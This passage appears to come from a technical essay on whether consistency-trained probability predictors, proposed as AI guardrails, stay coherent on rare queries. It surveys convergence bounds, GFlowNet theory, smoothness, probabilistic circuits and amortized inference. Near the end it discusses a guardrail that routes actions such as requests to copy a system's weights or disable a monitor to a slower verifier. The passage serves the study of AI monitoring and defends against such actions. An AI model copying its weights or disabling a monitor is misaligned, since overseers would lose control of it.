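Bengio and colleagues also use a condition that sounds stronger than Assumption 4.13. In proving Proposition 4.16, they take "approaches the posterior" to mean that the error on each query in the family, however rare, goes to zero as training resources grow.

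Even if the error on every query converges to zero, some queries may take longer than others. For example, given an endless list of queries, the first predictor in a sequence could be wrong by 0.5 on the first query only, the second predictor on the second query only, and so on. Each query is answered wrongly only once, so the error on it converges to zero, but every predictor is still wrong by 0.5 on some query. Convergence on each query separately is called pointwise convergence. A developer who has to stop at some step needs uniform convergence, in which a single error limit covers all queries and shrinks to zero.

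Bengio and colleagues limit the length of queries, so a fixed vocabulary allows only finitely many. The average error then converges to zero exactly when the error on every query does, provided π gives every query some weight. If the rarest query has weight p and the average squared error is below 0.01 · p, the error on every query is below 0.1.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible queries of 100 tokens. If π draws them uniformly, each has a probability p near 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and the loss has to fall below 10⁻⁴⁷². The smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a computer using it would round such a loss to zero.

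Most of those strings are gibberish, and a sensible π would give them no weight. But English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, by a common estimate, which leaves about 10¹²⁰ plausible texts of that length. The guarantee therefore holds only when the loss is too small for any training run to reach or measure.

### Contradictions that every sampled check misses

A predictor can have a large residual on a check that training seldom samples. It can also be incoherent when every sampled check has a residual of exactly zero.

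Let A, B and C be three statements, each with a probability of 0.5. For each pair, the predictor assigns probability 1 to exactly one of the two being true, so Q(B|A) = 0 and Q(B|not A) = 1, and likewise for the other pairs. Every check on a single pair passes. For example, the product rule gives 0.5 × 0 = 0 for A and B together, and the law of total probability gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for B. But no joint distribution over all three statements fits these probabilities, because at least two of the three must have the same truth value.

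The contradiction appears in a less common query, the probability of C given that A is true and B is false. The answer should be 0 because C always differs from A, but it should also be 1 because C always differs from B. If training only samples checks on pairs, the loss is zero with either answer, so training doesn't favor one over the other.

The example works even if the pairs aren't certain to differ. The three probabilities of differing can add up to at most 2, so the answers are incoherent whenever each probability is above 2/3. A check on all three statements would reveal this, which suggests sampling checks that cover more statements.

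Larger checks help only up to a point, because a contradiction can be spread thinly across many statements. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of 1,002 statements in a row, and its probability that any two differ in truth value is the number of statements between them divided by 1,000. Neighbors then have zero probability of differing, so all 1,002 statements must agree. But the first and last have 1,000 statements between them, so the predictor assigns a probability of 1 that they differ.

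A check on three statements relies on the fact that the first and third can differ in truth value only if the second differs from at least one of them. The probability that the first and third differ therefore can't exceed the sum of the probabilities that the other two pairs differ. The predictor violates this bound by exactly 0.001 for any three statements training picks, so the average squared residual is one in a million under every possible π, and covering every three-statement check would not reduce it. Small inconsistencies could add up in the same way over a long chain of inference from an unusual action to a harm.

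*On the Consistent Recovery of Joint Distributions from Conditionals* (Majid, Pukdee and colleagues, 2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a joint distribution to exist when a model supplies a conditional for every choice of known and unknown variables. All of the conditions have to hold, so ruling out incoherence on rare queries this way would mean checking every one, and there are very many.

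Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, count the degrees of freedom that allow a model to contradict itself. A joint distribution over three binary variables has 7 adjustable numbers. A model that predicts each variable from the other two supplies 12, so its predictions must satisfy at least five independent constraints to be consistent. By the same formula, a model of 300 binary variables supplies about 150 times as many numbers as the joint distribution has. A training run can sample only a tiny fraction of the constraints.

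### What theorems on flow networks assume

The closest existing mathematics to this problem comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object, such as a molecule, piece by piece, and is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a given reward. Training calculates the weight on a path in two ways, forward from the empty start and backward from the finished object's reward, and penalizes the squared difference between the logarithms of the two results. If the difference is zero on every path, the network samples from the correct distribution.

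This is a consistency loss, and a small value of it does imply something global. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that the quantity minimized in one standard form of training is an upper limit on the divergence between the network's distribution and the target. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, make the role of sampling explicit. For complete paths, their Theorem 3.2 implies

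divergence ≤ 2 · √(2 · C · loss)

Here the divergence is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the loss is half the mean squared logarithmic difference. C, which corresponds to W, is the largest ratio between a path's share of the disagreement between the forward and backward distributions and its probability of being sampled. With a loss of one in a million, the bound is 0.028 if C is 100 and 2.8 if C is a million. If a path on which the two distributions disagree has zero probability of being sampled in training, C is infinite, and Hu and colleagues call the bound valid but vacuous.

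They also prove that, under uniform coverage and some conditions on the network, a hundred times more training cuts the divergence about tenfold, down to a floor set by what the network can represent. This is much stronger than proving convergence at an unknown speed, but coverage is an assumption of the theorem.

Even a good bound on the divergence may not keep a rare conditional accurate. In the earlier example of the unusual action, the faulty correction that makes the action look fifty times safer can add as little as 0.0002 to the divergence, far below 0.028. *When do GFlowNets learn the right distribution?* (2025) finds a similar pattern inside the network, where the harm from one inconsistent step depends on how much probability flows through it. Errors on rare branches hardly affect the overall distribution. But a query conditioned on a rare branch divides by that branch's small probability,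 which removes the factor that kept the error small.

Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, give an example where the total variation distance, which is the largest error in the probability of any event, is tiny but the squared logarithmic difference on one path is large. A network has learned a large tree of outcomes, and then one nearly worthless outcome becomes as valuable as the others. Suppose there are a million outcomes and the network still gives this one a millionth of its proper share. The total variation distance is only about one in a million, while the squared logarithmic difference on the path to that outcome is about 191.

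Such a path would produce a large loss if it were sampled in training. If all paths are equally likely to be sampled, it adds about 0.0002 to the average loss. If paths are sampled from the network's own distribution, it has a probability of one in a trillion and adds about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. When a model is trained on its own samples, the average loss therefore barely reflects the outcomes the model most underestimates.

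Lei and colleagues prove a guarantee without a coverage ratio, but it requires a limit on every path. If no path has a logarithmic difference above 0.001, the total variation distance is at most 0.002. If the limit applies only to individual steps, the bound weakens as paths get longer, reaching 0.86 at 1,000 steps, because inconsistencies add up along a path as they did in the row of 1,002 statements. Nobody can check every path, so Lei and colleagues use random samples, which let them certify only the overall distance.

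The coverage problem appears in an experiment from *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025). Networks assembled sets of numbered elements, each of which added to the reward, but training never used element 1. If the sets contain three of 32 elements, about 91% of all possible sets leave out element 1 and so remain available for training. Networks trained this way failed to learn the right distribution even when the permitted sets made up more than 90% of the total, while networks that sometimes chose elements at random succeeded. The paper also gives the first informative generalization bounds for GFlowNets, but these limit an average error. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024) defines generalization itself as a bound on the expected loss under a test distribution.

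The experiment is harder than the task a conditional predictor faces. Its training data contained no information about the value of element 1, so no method could have inferred it. A missing conditional probability, however, can often be calculated from the predictor's other answers using the product rule. The failure therefore shows that covering a high share of cases is not enough, but it does not show how well a network fills in a probability that its other answers determine.

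### Average and worst-case error in physics

Researchers on physics-informed networks have studied the gap between average and worst-case residuals for longer. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) gives a small example in which a network trained at 50 points reached a loss of 0.00037, which corresponds to a typical residual of about 0.019. The residual stayed within about 0.03 over most of the interval but rose steeply at both ends. To guarantee a maximum, the tutorial divides the interval into 10,000 pieces and bounds the residual throughout each one. This takes little computation for one variable, but dividing 100 variables just as finely would produce 10⁴⁰⁰ pieces.

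A solution can also have a small residual but a large error. *Astral* (2024) describes a function made of straight segments whose residual is zero everywhere except at one kink. The error can be arbitrarily large, and a finite sample of points will easily miss the kink.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L^2 Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, show that a small average loss can accompany a large error even without kinks or missed points. They study an equation from control theory whose solution gives the lowest expected cost from each state of a system. For one such equation with at least eight state variables, some smooth functions satisfy the final condition exactly and have an arbitrarily small squared residual, integrated over the whole domain, but are arbitrarily far from the solution.

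Wang and colleagues also prove that a small loss does imply a small error if the loss uses a high enough power of the residual, one that grows with the number of variables. A higher power also tightens the bound for a single check. If the loss averages the k-th power of the residual, and e is the k-th root of that average, so that it is on the same scale as a residual, then |r| ≤ e / p^(1/k). With e = 0.001 and p at one in a million, this bound falls from 1 at k = 2 to 0.002 at k = 20.

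But a developer has to know the average of the twentieth powers, and a sample that misses the rare check gives no information about how much that check adds to the average. The higher power turns a rare large residual into a large penalty only after the check has come up in training. Wang and colleagues therefore search for the points with the largest residuals instead of sampling at random.

Other theorems restrict the network instead of requiring coverage. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, prove that a vanishing residual guarantees convergence if all the approximations lie in a compact set, which roughly means they can't develop ever sharper spikes. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) says that loss values at fixed points give no guarantee, calls this problem structural, and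 derives its own error limits from the equations of a particular numerical grid. Predictors of conditional probabilities have neither a grid nor a known limit on sharpness.

No published theorem appears to use the average loss alone to bound the residual of a conditional query never sampled in training. Defenders of trained coherence also have to assume some property of the network or of the laws being checked.

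### Smoothness

One such property is smoothness. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its values at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between them. If the residual has this property, and every query lies within distance d of a tested one whose residual is at most e, then no residual exceeds e + K · d. With e = 0.01, K = 2 and d = 0.02, the limit is 0.05, even for queries never drawn in training.

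A low average can replace the individual tests. Suppose π gives a probability of at least m to the neighborhood of radius d around every check. Each neighborhood then contains some check with a residual of at most √(L/m), so every residual is at most √(L/m) + K · d. The first term is the earlier bound for a single check with m in place of p, so the new bound could be much tighter. It requires a known K and a notion of distance under which a manageable number of neighborhoods covers all the queries.

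K is hard to obtain for transformers, the usual networks for language. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that standard attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, has no finite K if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For inputs of limited size, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives a local constant that can grow with the square root of the text's length. In two older language models, the measured constant grew with the fourth root on ordinary text and with the square root on specially constructed inputs. Constants also multiply from layer to layer, so thirty layers with a constant of 2 each give an overall limit of about a billion.

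Designers can instead change the network to make K finite. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a transformer with components replaced so that its Lipschitz constant is provably finite. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) shows how to build up a bound on the constant layer by layer for a network trained under Lipschitz constraints.

Distance is the harder problem, because a predictor should answer very differently when someone inserts "not" into a statement. If the correct answers are 0.99 and 0.01, and the two statements are a distance s apart, then the predictor's Lipschitz constant K must be at least 0.98/s. The bound then allows answers to change by 0.98 within a radius of s, so a useful neighborhood has to be smaller than a one-word edit and contains hardly more than one query.

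The residual could be much smoother than the predictor, since a coherent predictor has zero residual everywhere, however sharply its answers change. But we can't prove that the residual is smoother from the predictor's own constant, which limits how fast each answer in the check can change but doesn't determine whether the changes cancel. Proving that they cancel on untested queries would amount to proving the coherence in question.

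### Shared parameters

The bounds for single checks do not account for one set of weights producing every answer, so they allow predictors that no real network could represent.

A simple model shows how much sharing could help. Suppose every check has a list of features, such as mentioning a solvent or a closed room, and its residual is a sum of the features with the same unknown coefficients everywhere. Then for any check q, sampled or not,

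r(q)² ≤ L · h(q)

The factor h(q) is the leverage of q, which in regression measures how unusual q's combination of features is under π. Its average over π equals the number of independent features. With 1,000 independent features and a loss of one in a million, a check with average leverage has a residual of at most about 0.03, even if that exact check never came up in training.

This states the argument from shared language and shared mechanisms mathematically. A query can be entirely new as long as its features are common. But if one of its features appears in only one sampled check in a million, its leverage is at least a million, and the bound is again 1. In the experiment by da Silva and colleagues, element 1 was a feature with a frequency of zero, so covering more than 90% of the sets didn't help. Extrapolating to an accident might be safe if it combines familiar chemicals in a new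 way, but might not be if it depends on an unfamiliar reaction.

The bound would apply to a real predictor only if the residual were linear in a fixed list of features, but deep networks learn their features during training. Hu and colleagues use a local version, in which the features are the directions in which small weight changes would alter the inconsistency. They still keep coverage as a separate condition, because a weight change that has no effect on sampled paths may affect others.

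Knowing only that the correct function is a neural network is not enough to guarantee accuracy on every input from a practical number of samples. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the network's depth and the number of input dimensions, whatever the training method. This result is for the worst case over all functions that such networks can represent, and the functions that matter in practice may be much easier to learn.

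There is some evidence that shared weights extend coherence beyond the sample. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024) study networks that never visit most of the possible objects. They find that the functions these networks learn have an underlying structure that helps them generalize. The networks were sensitive to training on paths from other sources, but the reward they implicitly learned was robust to changes in the training distribution. The study does not estimate h(q) or anything like it.

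### Linearity testing

In one famous case, random local checks do imply global consistency. Around 1990 the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld studied programs that take a string of bits and return one bit. Such a program is linear if its output is the parity of some fixed subset of the input bits (1 if an odd number of them are ones, 0 otherwise). To test a program f, one draws two random strings x and y and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), where + means adding bit by bit without carrying.

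Mihir Bellare and colleagues proved a sharper version in 1996. If the check fails with probability ε, then some linear function agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of the inputs. There are far too many 300-bit strings to list, but after 4,600 random checks without a failure, a tester can be 99% confident that f matches one linear function on 99.9% of them.

The one input that matters could still be in the fraction ε where f is wrong. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also addressed this problem. Their method finds the linear function's value at any x by drawing a random y and computing f(x + y) + f(y). Each of the two inputs is individually uniformly random, whatever x is, so the result is wrong with probability at most 2ε. Repeating this with new values of y and taking a majority vote makes an error very unlikely, even if f(x) itself is wrong and no test ever included x.

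This is what a designer would want for the probability of a rare harm. It works because linearity relates every input to random ones, and because adding y a second time undoes the first addition. The laws of probability provide no similar method. Combining a with a random statement b by "and" can't be undone, since the probability of "a and b" doesn't determine that of a. Combining them as "exactly one of a and b is true" can be undone by repeating the operation with b, but the probability of the combined statement doesn't follow from the probabilities of a and b. If those are both 0.5, it can be anything from 0 to 1, and the three-statement example relies on this.

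A version for conditional probabilities would also have to tolerate small residuals instead of counting exact failures, and its checks would have to use queries that are typical under π. The product rule rewrites Q(harm|a) as Q(a and harm)/Q(a), but both queries still involve the unusual action. Causal assumptions can remove a from part of the calculation. If the mixed cleaners in the earlier example cause harm only through the toxic gas, the probability of harm given the gas is the same whatever produced it, and training may have covered that query well. But the calculation still needs the probability of the gas given the action, which is as rarely queried as the original probability.

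## The case for building coherence into the model

The bounds discussed so far cover unsampled queries only if the designer also assumes something about coverage, smoothness or shared features. Advocates of built-in coherence would instead change the model so that it cannot break the laws of probability, however it is trained. Language models already satisfy one law this way. Their next-word probabilities always add up to 1 because the last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers and divides each by their sum. This holds without a training penalty, even after texts that nobody has written before.

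The same method can make separate answers consistent with each other. Suppose one formula predicts rain from wind and another predicts wind from rain, and each has a weight for how far one event shifts the log-odds of the other. The two formulas fit a single joint distribution only if the weights are equal. Separate training will usually produce slightly different weights. A penalty would bring them closer, while using one shared number in both formulas would make them equal. Wu and colleagues build joint distributions with one shared number for each pair of variables. A model has to derive all its answers from one joint distribution to satisfy every law of probability at once.

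### Predicting in a fixed order

An autoregressive model puts the variables in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The chain rule multiplies the predictions:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂|x₁) · … · P(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Any set of predictions between 0 and 1 gives a valid joint distribution here, even if the network is untrained. Three yes-or-no variables require 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 predictions, and their joint distribution has exactly seven free parameters, so the predictions cannot conflict.

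In the earlier example of rain and wind, no joint distribution fitted the predictor's four answers. A model that predicts rain first stores only three numbers: 0.3 for rain, 0.8 for wind with rain and 0.4 for wind without it. It has to calculate the probability of rain given wind from these numbers, as 0.24 / 0.52 = 0.46, so the contradiction can't arise.

Most large language models are autoregressive, so they define a joint distribution over texts, but this does not make their beliefs about facts coherent. The chain rule allows any pair of probabilities for "yes" after two different questions, even if the second question negates the first. To get coherent beliefs about the world, a designer would have to list basic statements, train the network to predict their truth values in order, and calculate the probability of "a and b" from the variables for a and b. Paraphrases would have to map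 to the same variable. The network would also have to learn every logical link between the listed statements, because a joint distribution can still give a positive probability to an impossible combination. No practical list could cover all the statements that Bengio and colleagues' predictor has to handle.

### What a rare condition costs

*Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (2022) explains that a fixed-order model answers quickly when the known variables come first in the order. For other queries, an exact answer still requires the enormous sum over unknown variables.

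The simplest alternative is rejection sampling. The program draws complete scenarios from the model, discards those in which the condition is false, and counts how often y is true in the rest. If the condition has a probability of one in a million, the program draws a million scenarios on average for each one it keeps. To estimate a conditional probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, it must keep about 100 scenarios, which requires about 100 million draws. At 1,000 draws a second, this takes about 28 hours. For a conditional probability of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.001, it needs about 10 billion draws, which take nearly four months.

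A designer can avoid much of this extra sampling by choosing the order well. If the action comes before its consequences, the program can set the action and draw only the consequences. It then discards no draws, however rare the action is, and 10,000 draws give a standard error of at most 0.005. The program has to discard draws again when the condition includes something late in the order, such as an alarm that the action set off.

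Forcing the alarm to be true and weighting each scenario by the alarm's probability in it can still fail without warning. Suppose a seal is cracked with a probability of 0.00001. If it is cracked, the alarm sounds with a probability of 0.1 and the probability of harm is 0.9. If it is not, those probabilities are one in a billion and 0.01. Given the alarm, the seal is almost certainly cracked, so the probability of harm is about 0.9. But a program that forces the alarm and draws 1,000 scenarios has a 99% chance of never drawing a cracked seal. All its scenarios then have the same weight, and it gives a stable estimate near 0.01.

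A fast predictor could help by proposing likely causes. If it proposes a cracked seal half the time when given the alarm, a few dozen draws are enough, because the joint distribution still sets the weights and corrects for the proposals. The predictor's contradictions then affect how quickly the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to. Liu, Ramadge and Adams (2023), in *Generative Marginalization Models*, mention a 2017 test of this idea on a synthetic network. The method can still fail without warning if the predictor almost never proposes the true cause.

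No sampling trick works for every model. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, use a construction that also shows why rare conditions are hard. Take a logical formula f with n inputs, set the inputs by fair coin tosses, and toss one more coin, Y. Let Z be true in two cases:

- Y is heads and the inputs satisfy f.
- Y is tails and every input is 1.

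A fixed-order model represents this easily, since it predicts 0.5 for each coin and then checks f. If k input combinations satisfy f, the probability that Y is heads given Z is k / (k + 1). This is 0 if f has no solution and at least 0.5 if it has one, so anyone who could always estimate it to within 0.2 could tell whether any formula has a solution. That problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem intractable. With 300 inputs and one solution, the unconditional probability of Z is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which is easy to estimate to within 0.01 because 0 is close enough. The conditional probability is hard to estimate because calculating it involves dividing by this tiny number.

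### Circuits that sum exactly

The habilitation thesis *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) calls probabilistic inference "a computational nightmare" and recommends models whose structure keeps the sums inference requires short. A probabilistic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications whose inputs are simple distributions over single variables. A product node multiplies distributions over separate sets of variables, and a sum node takes a weighted average of distributions over the same variables.

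Suppose a small circuit has two weather types. Storms have a weight of 0.3 and give rain a probability of 0.8 and wind 0.9, and calm weather has a weight of 0.7 and gives rain 0.1 and wind 0.2. The probability of rain and wind together is

0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.23

To get the probability of wind alone, the program replaces every input for rain with 1, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The probability of rain given wind is 0.23 / 0.41 = 0.56. Each of the two passes takes time proportional to the number of connections, so a condition with a probability of one in a million takes no longer to handle than one with a probability of a half.

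The structure that makes this possible also limits what a circuit of practical size can represent. Leland and Choi's formula gives one proof. If a model with fast marginals approximated the uniform distribution over the solutions of their two-case condition to within a total variation distance of 0.25, one marginal, the probability that Y is heads, would show whether f has a solution. So unless P = NP, no efficient method can build such a model for every distribution. This applies to any design with fast marginals. But it is a worst-case result, and the distributions that matter for safety may be easier.

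Better designs may also exist. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that some functions cannot be represented by small circuits of the known kinds even though their marginals can be computed quickly.

Circuits have improved but are still well behind neural networks on language. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) replaced the large tables of weights in sum nodes with products of sparse ones. At their largest size, 524,288 hidden states, this cuts the arithmetic per token about 360-fold. On a benchmark of a billion words, their circuit reached a perplexity of 190, compared with 321 for the earlier circuit and at most 40 for a neural diffusion model. A perplexity of 190 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a uniform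 choice among 190 tokens. The gap with neural models was much smaller for predicting single characters, at 1.57 bits per character against at most 1.47.

*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap on language to two features of circuits. One is that a circuit predicts the next token by averaging a limited number of fixed distributions. An average can give a token more than 50% probability only if at least one of those distributions does, and each distribution can do so for only one token. A circuit with 128 hidden states at its output can therefore give more than 50% probability to at most 128 different tokens, out of a vocabulary of 50,257. When Zhao and colleagues put a softmax on top of the hidden states, the loss fell sharply, and on a small corpus of news text the model came close to a two-layer transformer. But the softmax divides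 by a total that depends on all the earlier words, so the sums over unknown words no longer split into small parts, and the model loses the exact marginals that were the reason to use a circuit.

The other feature is a fixed plan for combining variables. On synthetic data in which nearby tokens depended on each other, a circuit with a matching plan had a loss of 3.16, close to the transformer's 3.02, while a circuit whose plan matched distant dependencies had a loss of 6.28. Real language contains both nearby and distant dependencies. Zhao and colleagues prove that circuits combining several plans can be far more compact. Such a combination reduced the loss from 6.22 to 5.43 on mixed synthetic data but brought no improvement on the news text.

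### Answering in any order

The obvious way to regain speed is to train one network to predict any variable from any others. Masked language models, which fill in hidden words, do this, as do masked diffusion models, which start with every token hidden and reveal them in random order. Each order defines a valid joint distribution through the chain rule, as *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) points out, but the distributions from different orders need not agree. Their average is also a valid joint distribution, but the network's direct predictions generally don't match the conditionals of that average.

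Majid and colleagues derive conditions for such answers to fit one joint distribution. If the model always predicts all the hidden variables from all the visible ones, a condition they call path consistency is necessary. If it gives an answer for every choice of known and unknown variables, autoregressive consistency and swap consistency are together necessary and sufficient. Roughly, autoregressive consistency requires the answer for several variables to equal the product of answers for one variable at a time, and swap consistency requires that product to stay the same when two neighboring variables are swapped. If both hold everywhere, the model's answer for all variables when none are known is the joint distribution, and the product rule relates every other answer to it.

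Probabilistic circuits and fixed-order models that calculate their remaining answers by exact summation satisfy both conditions automatically. Majid and colleagues show that standard discriminative models, which map known variables directly to predictions, may not satisfy both. In their experiments, common architectures also had trouble learning the true conditionals. With 300 yes-or-no variables, there are about 10¹⁴⁷ swaps to check if we count every way to set the other variables to true, false or unknown.

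Processing the variables in alphabetical order for every query would prevent disagreement between orders, but it would not make the model coherent. The model could estimate the probability of flood and rain without considering wind, or it could estimate the probability of flood and rain with wind and without wind, then add the two. The two results should be equal, but nothing in the network guarantees that they are.

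Revealing several variables at once adds another error. *Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (2025) explains that many masked models save time by predicting the hidden tokens as if they were independent. In the fixed-order weather example, treating rain and wind as independent would give them a joint probability of 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.156 instead of 0.24.

*Deep Multivariate Models with Parametric Conditionals* (2026) defines a single joint distribution as the one a program settles into when it repeatedly redraws variables from the learned conditionals. To answer a conditional query, the program holds the known variables fixed and runs the process again. This discards no scenarios but takes many steps. If the learned conditionals are inconsistent, the run with fixed variables may settle into something other than the conditional of the original joint distribution.

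Liu and colleagues chose speed. Their marginalization model is a network that takes any set of known values and returns their joint probability in one pass. A second network predicts single variables, and training penalizes the squared logarithmic residual of the product rule. A conditional probability is then the ratio of two marginals. They tested the model on small black-and-white images of handwritten digits and on Wikipedia text. The times are for a batch of 128 queries, and the correlation compares each model's estimates with those of the most accurate model, which in both cases was the any-order one:

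| Data | Model | Seconds | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Any-order autoregressive | 132 | 0.99 |
| Digits | Marginalization model | 0.018 | 0.99 |
| Digits | Probabilistic circuit | 0.015 | 0.75 |
| Text | Any-order autoregressive | 41 | 0.987 |
| Text | Marginalization model | 0.005 | 0.945 |

The speedup is several thousandfold, but the correlations are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look. The marginalization model learned from the same kind of conditionals that supplied the comparison values, which favors it over the circuit. A high correlation also allows large errors. At 0.98, the unexplained part has a standard deviation about a fifth that of the estimates. If the logarithms of the marginals have a standard deviation of 50, a typical error is 10, which puts the marginal itself off by a factor of about 22,000. Such errors need not cancel when the model takes the ratio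 of two marginals.

This penalty is the consistency loss again. The digit images have 784 pixels, giving about 10³⁷⁷ distinct product-rule constraints, and training samples them from a distribution the designer chooses. Liu and colleagues warn against trusting the estimates on data far from the training data. They tested this with pairs of molecules from families not used in training, where the task was to identify the drug in each pair. The marginalization model was correct 74% of the time and the slower any-order model 79%. Liu and colleagues leave to future work a network that satisfies the sum rule by construction.

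### Coherent and wrong

The most serious objection to built-in coherence is that it does not make probabilities conditional on rare events accurate. Suppose an action has a probability of one in a million, and the true probability of harm given that action is 0.5. A fixed-order model that predicts the action first and harm second could put the probability of harm at 0.01 and still be perfectly coherent, because its joint probability for the action and harm would be lower by the same factor. This mistake raises the average data-fitting loss by only 1.6 millionths of a nat, the unit of loss for natural logarithms, and a data set of a million records would contain about one example of the action. Leland and Choi prove more generally that a model can be arbitrarily close to its target in total variation distance and still misstate some probability by an arbitrarily large factor.

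Building coherence into the model also makes some errors harder to detect. If a penalty-trained predictor is wrong on the query that matters, it may fail a coherence check there. A model with built-in coherence always passes, so its designer needs other evidence to detect an error, such as the predictions of a separately trained model.

Converting an existing predictor into a coherent model runs into the same problem with averages. Wu and colleagues study how to find the joint distribution that best matches a predictor's answers, and they stress that "best" has no meaning until someone chooses how much each query counts. They divide the remaining disagreement into three parts:

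- what no joint distribution could remove
- what the chosen family of joint distributions cannot represent
- what comes from having seen only some of the predictor's answers

For their pairwise models, they prove how fast the third part shrinks. With d yes-or-no variables and B randomly drawn queries, the average excess is proportional to the smaller of R√(d/B) and d²/B, where R limits the size of the model's weights. This rate holds for a certain range of B, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The resulting model is coherent on every query, but its closeness to the original predictor is again measured only on average. In tests on a predictor for tabular data, fitting the answers in one direction, such as y given x, did not always improve the answers for x given y.

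Defenders can reply that a coherent model gets a conditional probability wrong only if it gets one of the two probabilities that determine it wrong. In the example with Q(a) = 0.0001 and Q(a and harm) = 0.00005, a coherent model has to answer 0.5 when asked about harm given a, even if training never sampled that question. The penalty-trained predictor can have both values right and still answer 0.01. This reply is strongest when data determine the two probabilities more accurately than the conditional itself, for instance if accident records count both the uses of a machine and the injuries. It is weak if the model's only information about harm after a is its own guess.

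### A slow model for the decisive queries

A verifier can be slower than a guardrail that screens every output. It may need only a few conditional probabilities, and it could get those from a slow coherent model, using repeated sampling or an exact circuit for a small set of variables. A single stored batch of scenarios gives exactly coherent answers, because the frequencies in any fixed batch form a joint distribution. But a batch of a million scenarios has a 37% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million condition, in which case it can't be used to estimate probabilities given that condition.

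Suppose a guardrail screens a million actions a day with a fast predictor and sends 100 of them to a sampler that needs 28 hours for each. The sampling would occupy about 117 machines, which a large developer could afford. The difficulty is choosing the 100. If the system sends only actions that the fast predictor rates as risky, an action with a direct estimate of 0.01 and an implied risk of 0.5 may never reach the sampler. Designers could instead select by type of action, such as every request to copy the system's weights or disable a monitor, so that the choice does not depend on the estimate in doubt.

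## Evidence from amortized statistical inference and masked models

Measuring how far a consistency penalty reaches requires a setting where researchers can calculate the right answers, and statistics provides one. A scientist has a model with unknown parameters and wants their posterior distribution given some data. The usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, samples parameter values about as often as their posterior probability warrants. It is accurate but slow, and it has to start again for every new dataset. In amortized Bayesian inference, a network learns from simulated examples to produce the posterior for any dataset in one pass. The dataset plays the role of x in a conditional query. Researchers can compare the network's answer with a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run or, in simple models, with an exact formula.

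### Many estimates of one number

Let θ stand for the parameters and x for the data. Rearranging the product rule gives

p(x) = p(θ) · p(x|θ) / p(θ|x)

Here p(θ) is the prior and p(θ|x) is the posterior. The likelihood, p(x|θ), is the probability of the data if the parameters are θ. The marginal likelihood, p(x), is the probability of the data averaged over all parameter values. Since θ does not appear on the left, the right side must have the same value for every θ.

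Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.5 or 0.8, with equal prior probability, and it lands heads three times. Prior times likelihood is 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625 for the fair coin and 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.256 for the biased one. If a network gives them posterior probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the identity yields a marginal likelihood of 0.156 from the first and 0.427 from the second. The correct posterior probabilities, 0.196 and 0.804, both yield 0.3185.

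*Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024; first version 2023) turned this identity into a training penalty. For each dataset, the program draws several parameter values from the network's current posterior, estimates ln p(x) from each, and penalizes the variance of the estimates. The variance is 0.24 for the faulty coin posterior and zero for the correct one.

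The size of p(x) does not affect this variance, because it shifts every logarithm by the same amount. A dataset with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ can therefore produce as large a penalty as a common one, whereas the plain squared residual shrinks for rare datasets. Rarely queried datasets remain a problem, since the penalty acts only on the datasets that training draws.

In a standard test whose posterior is shaped like two crescents, a network trained with the penalty on 512 simulations was about as accurate as one trained without it on 4,096. This shows that the penalty reduces the amount of training data needed. But Schmitt and colleagues used the same simulator to generate the test datasets and the datasets on which they applied the penalty, so the result doesn't show whether the penalty helps on unfamiliar queries.

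### Data outside the simulated range

The penalty does not require the true parameter values, so researchers can also apply it to real data for which those values are unknown. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) used this in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* to train networks on data that their simulators would almost never produce.

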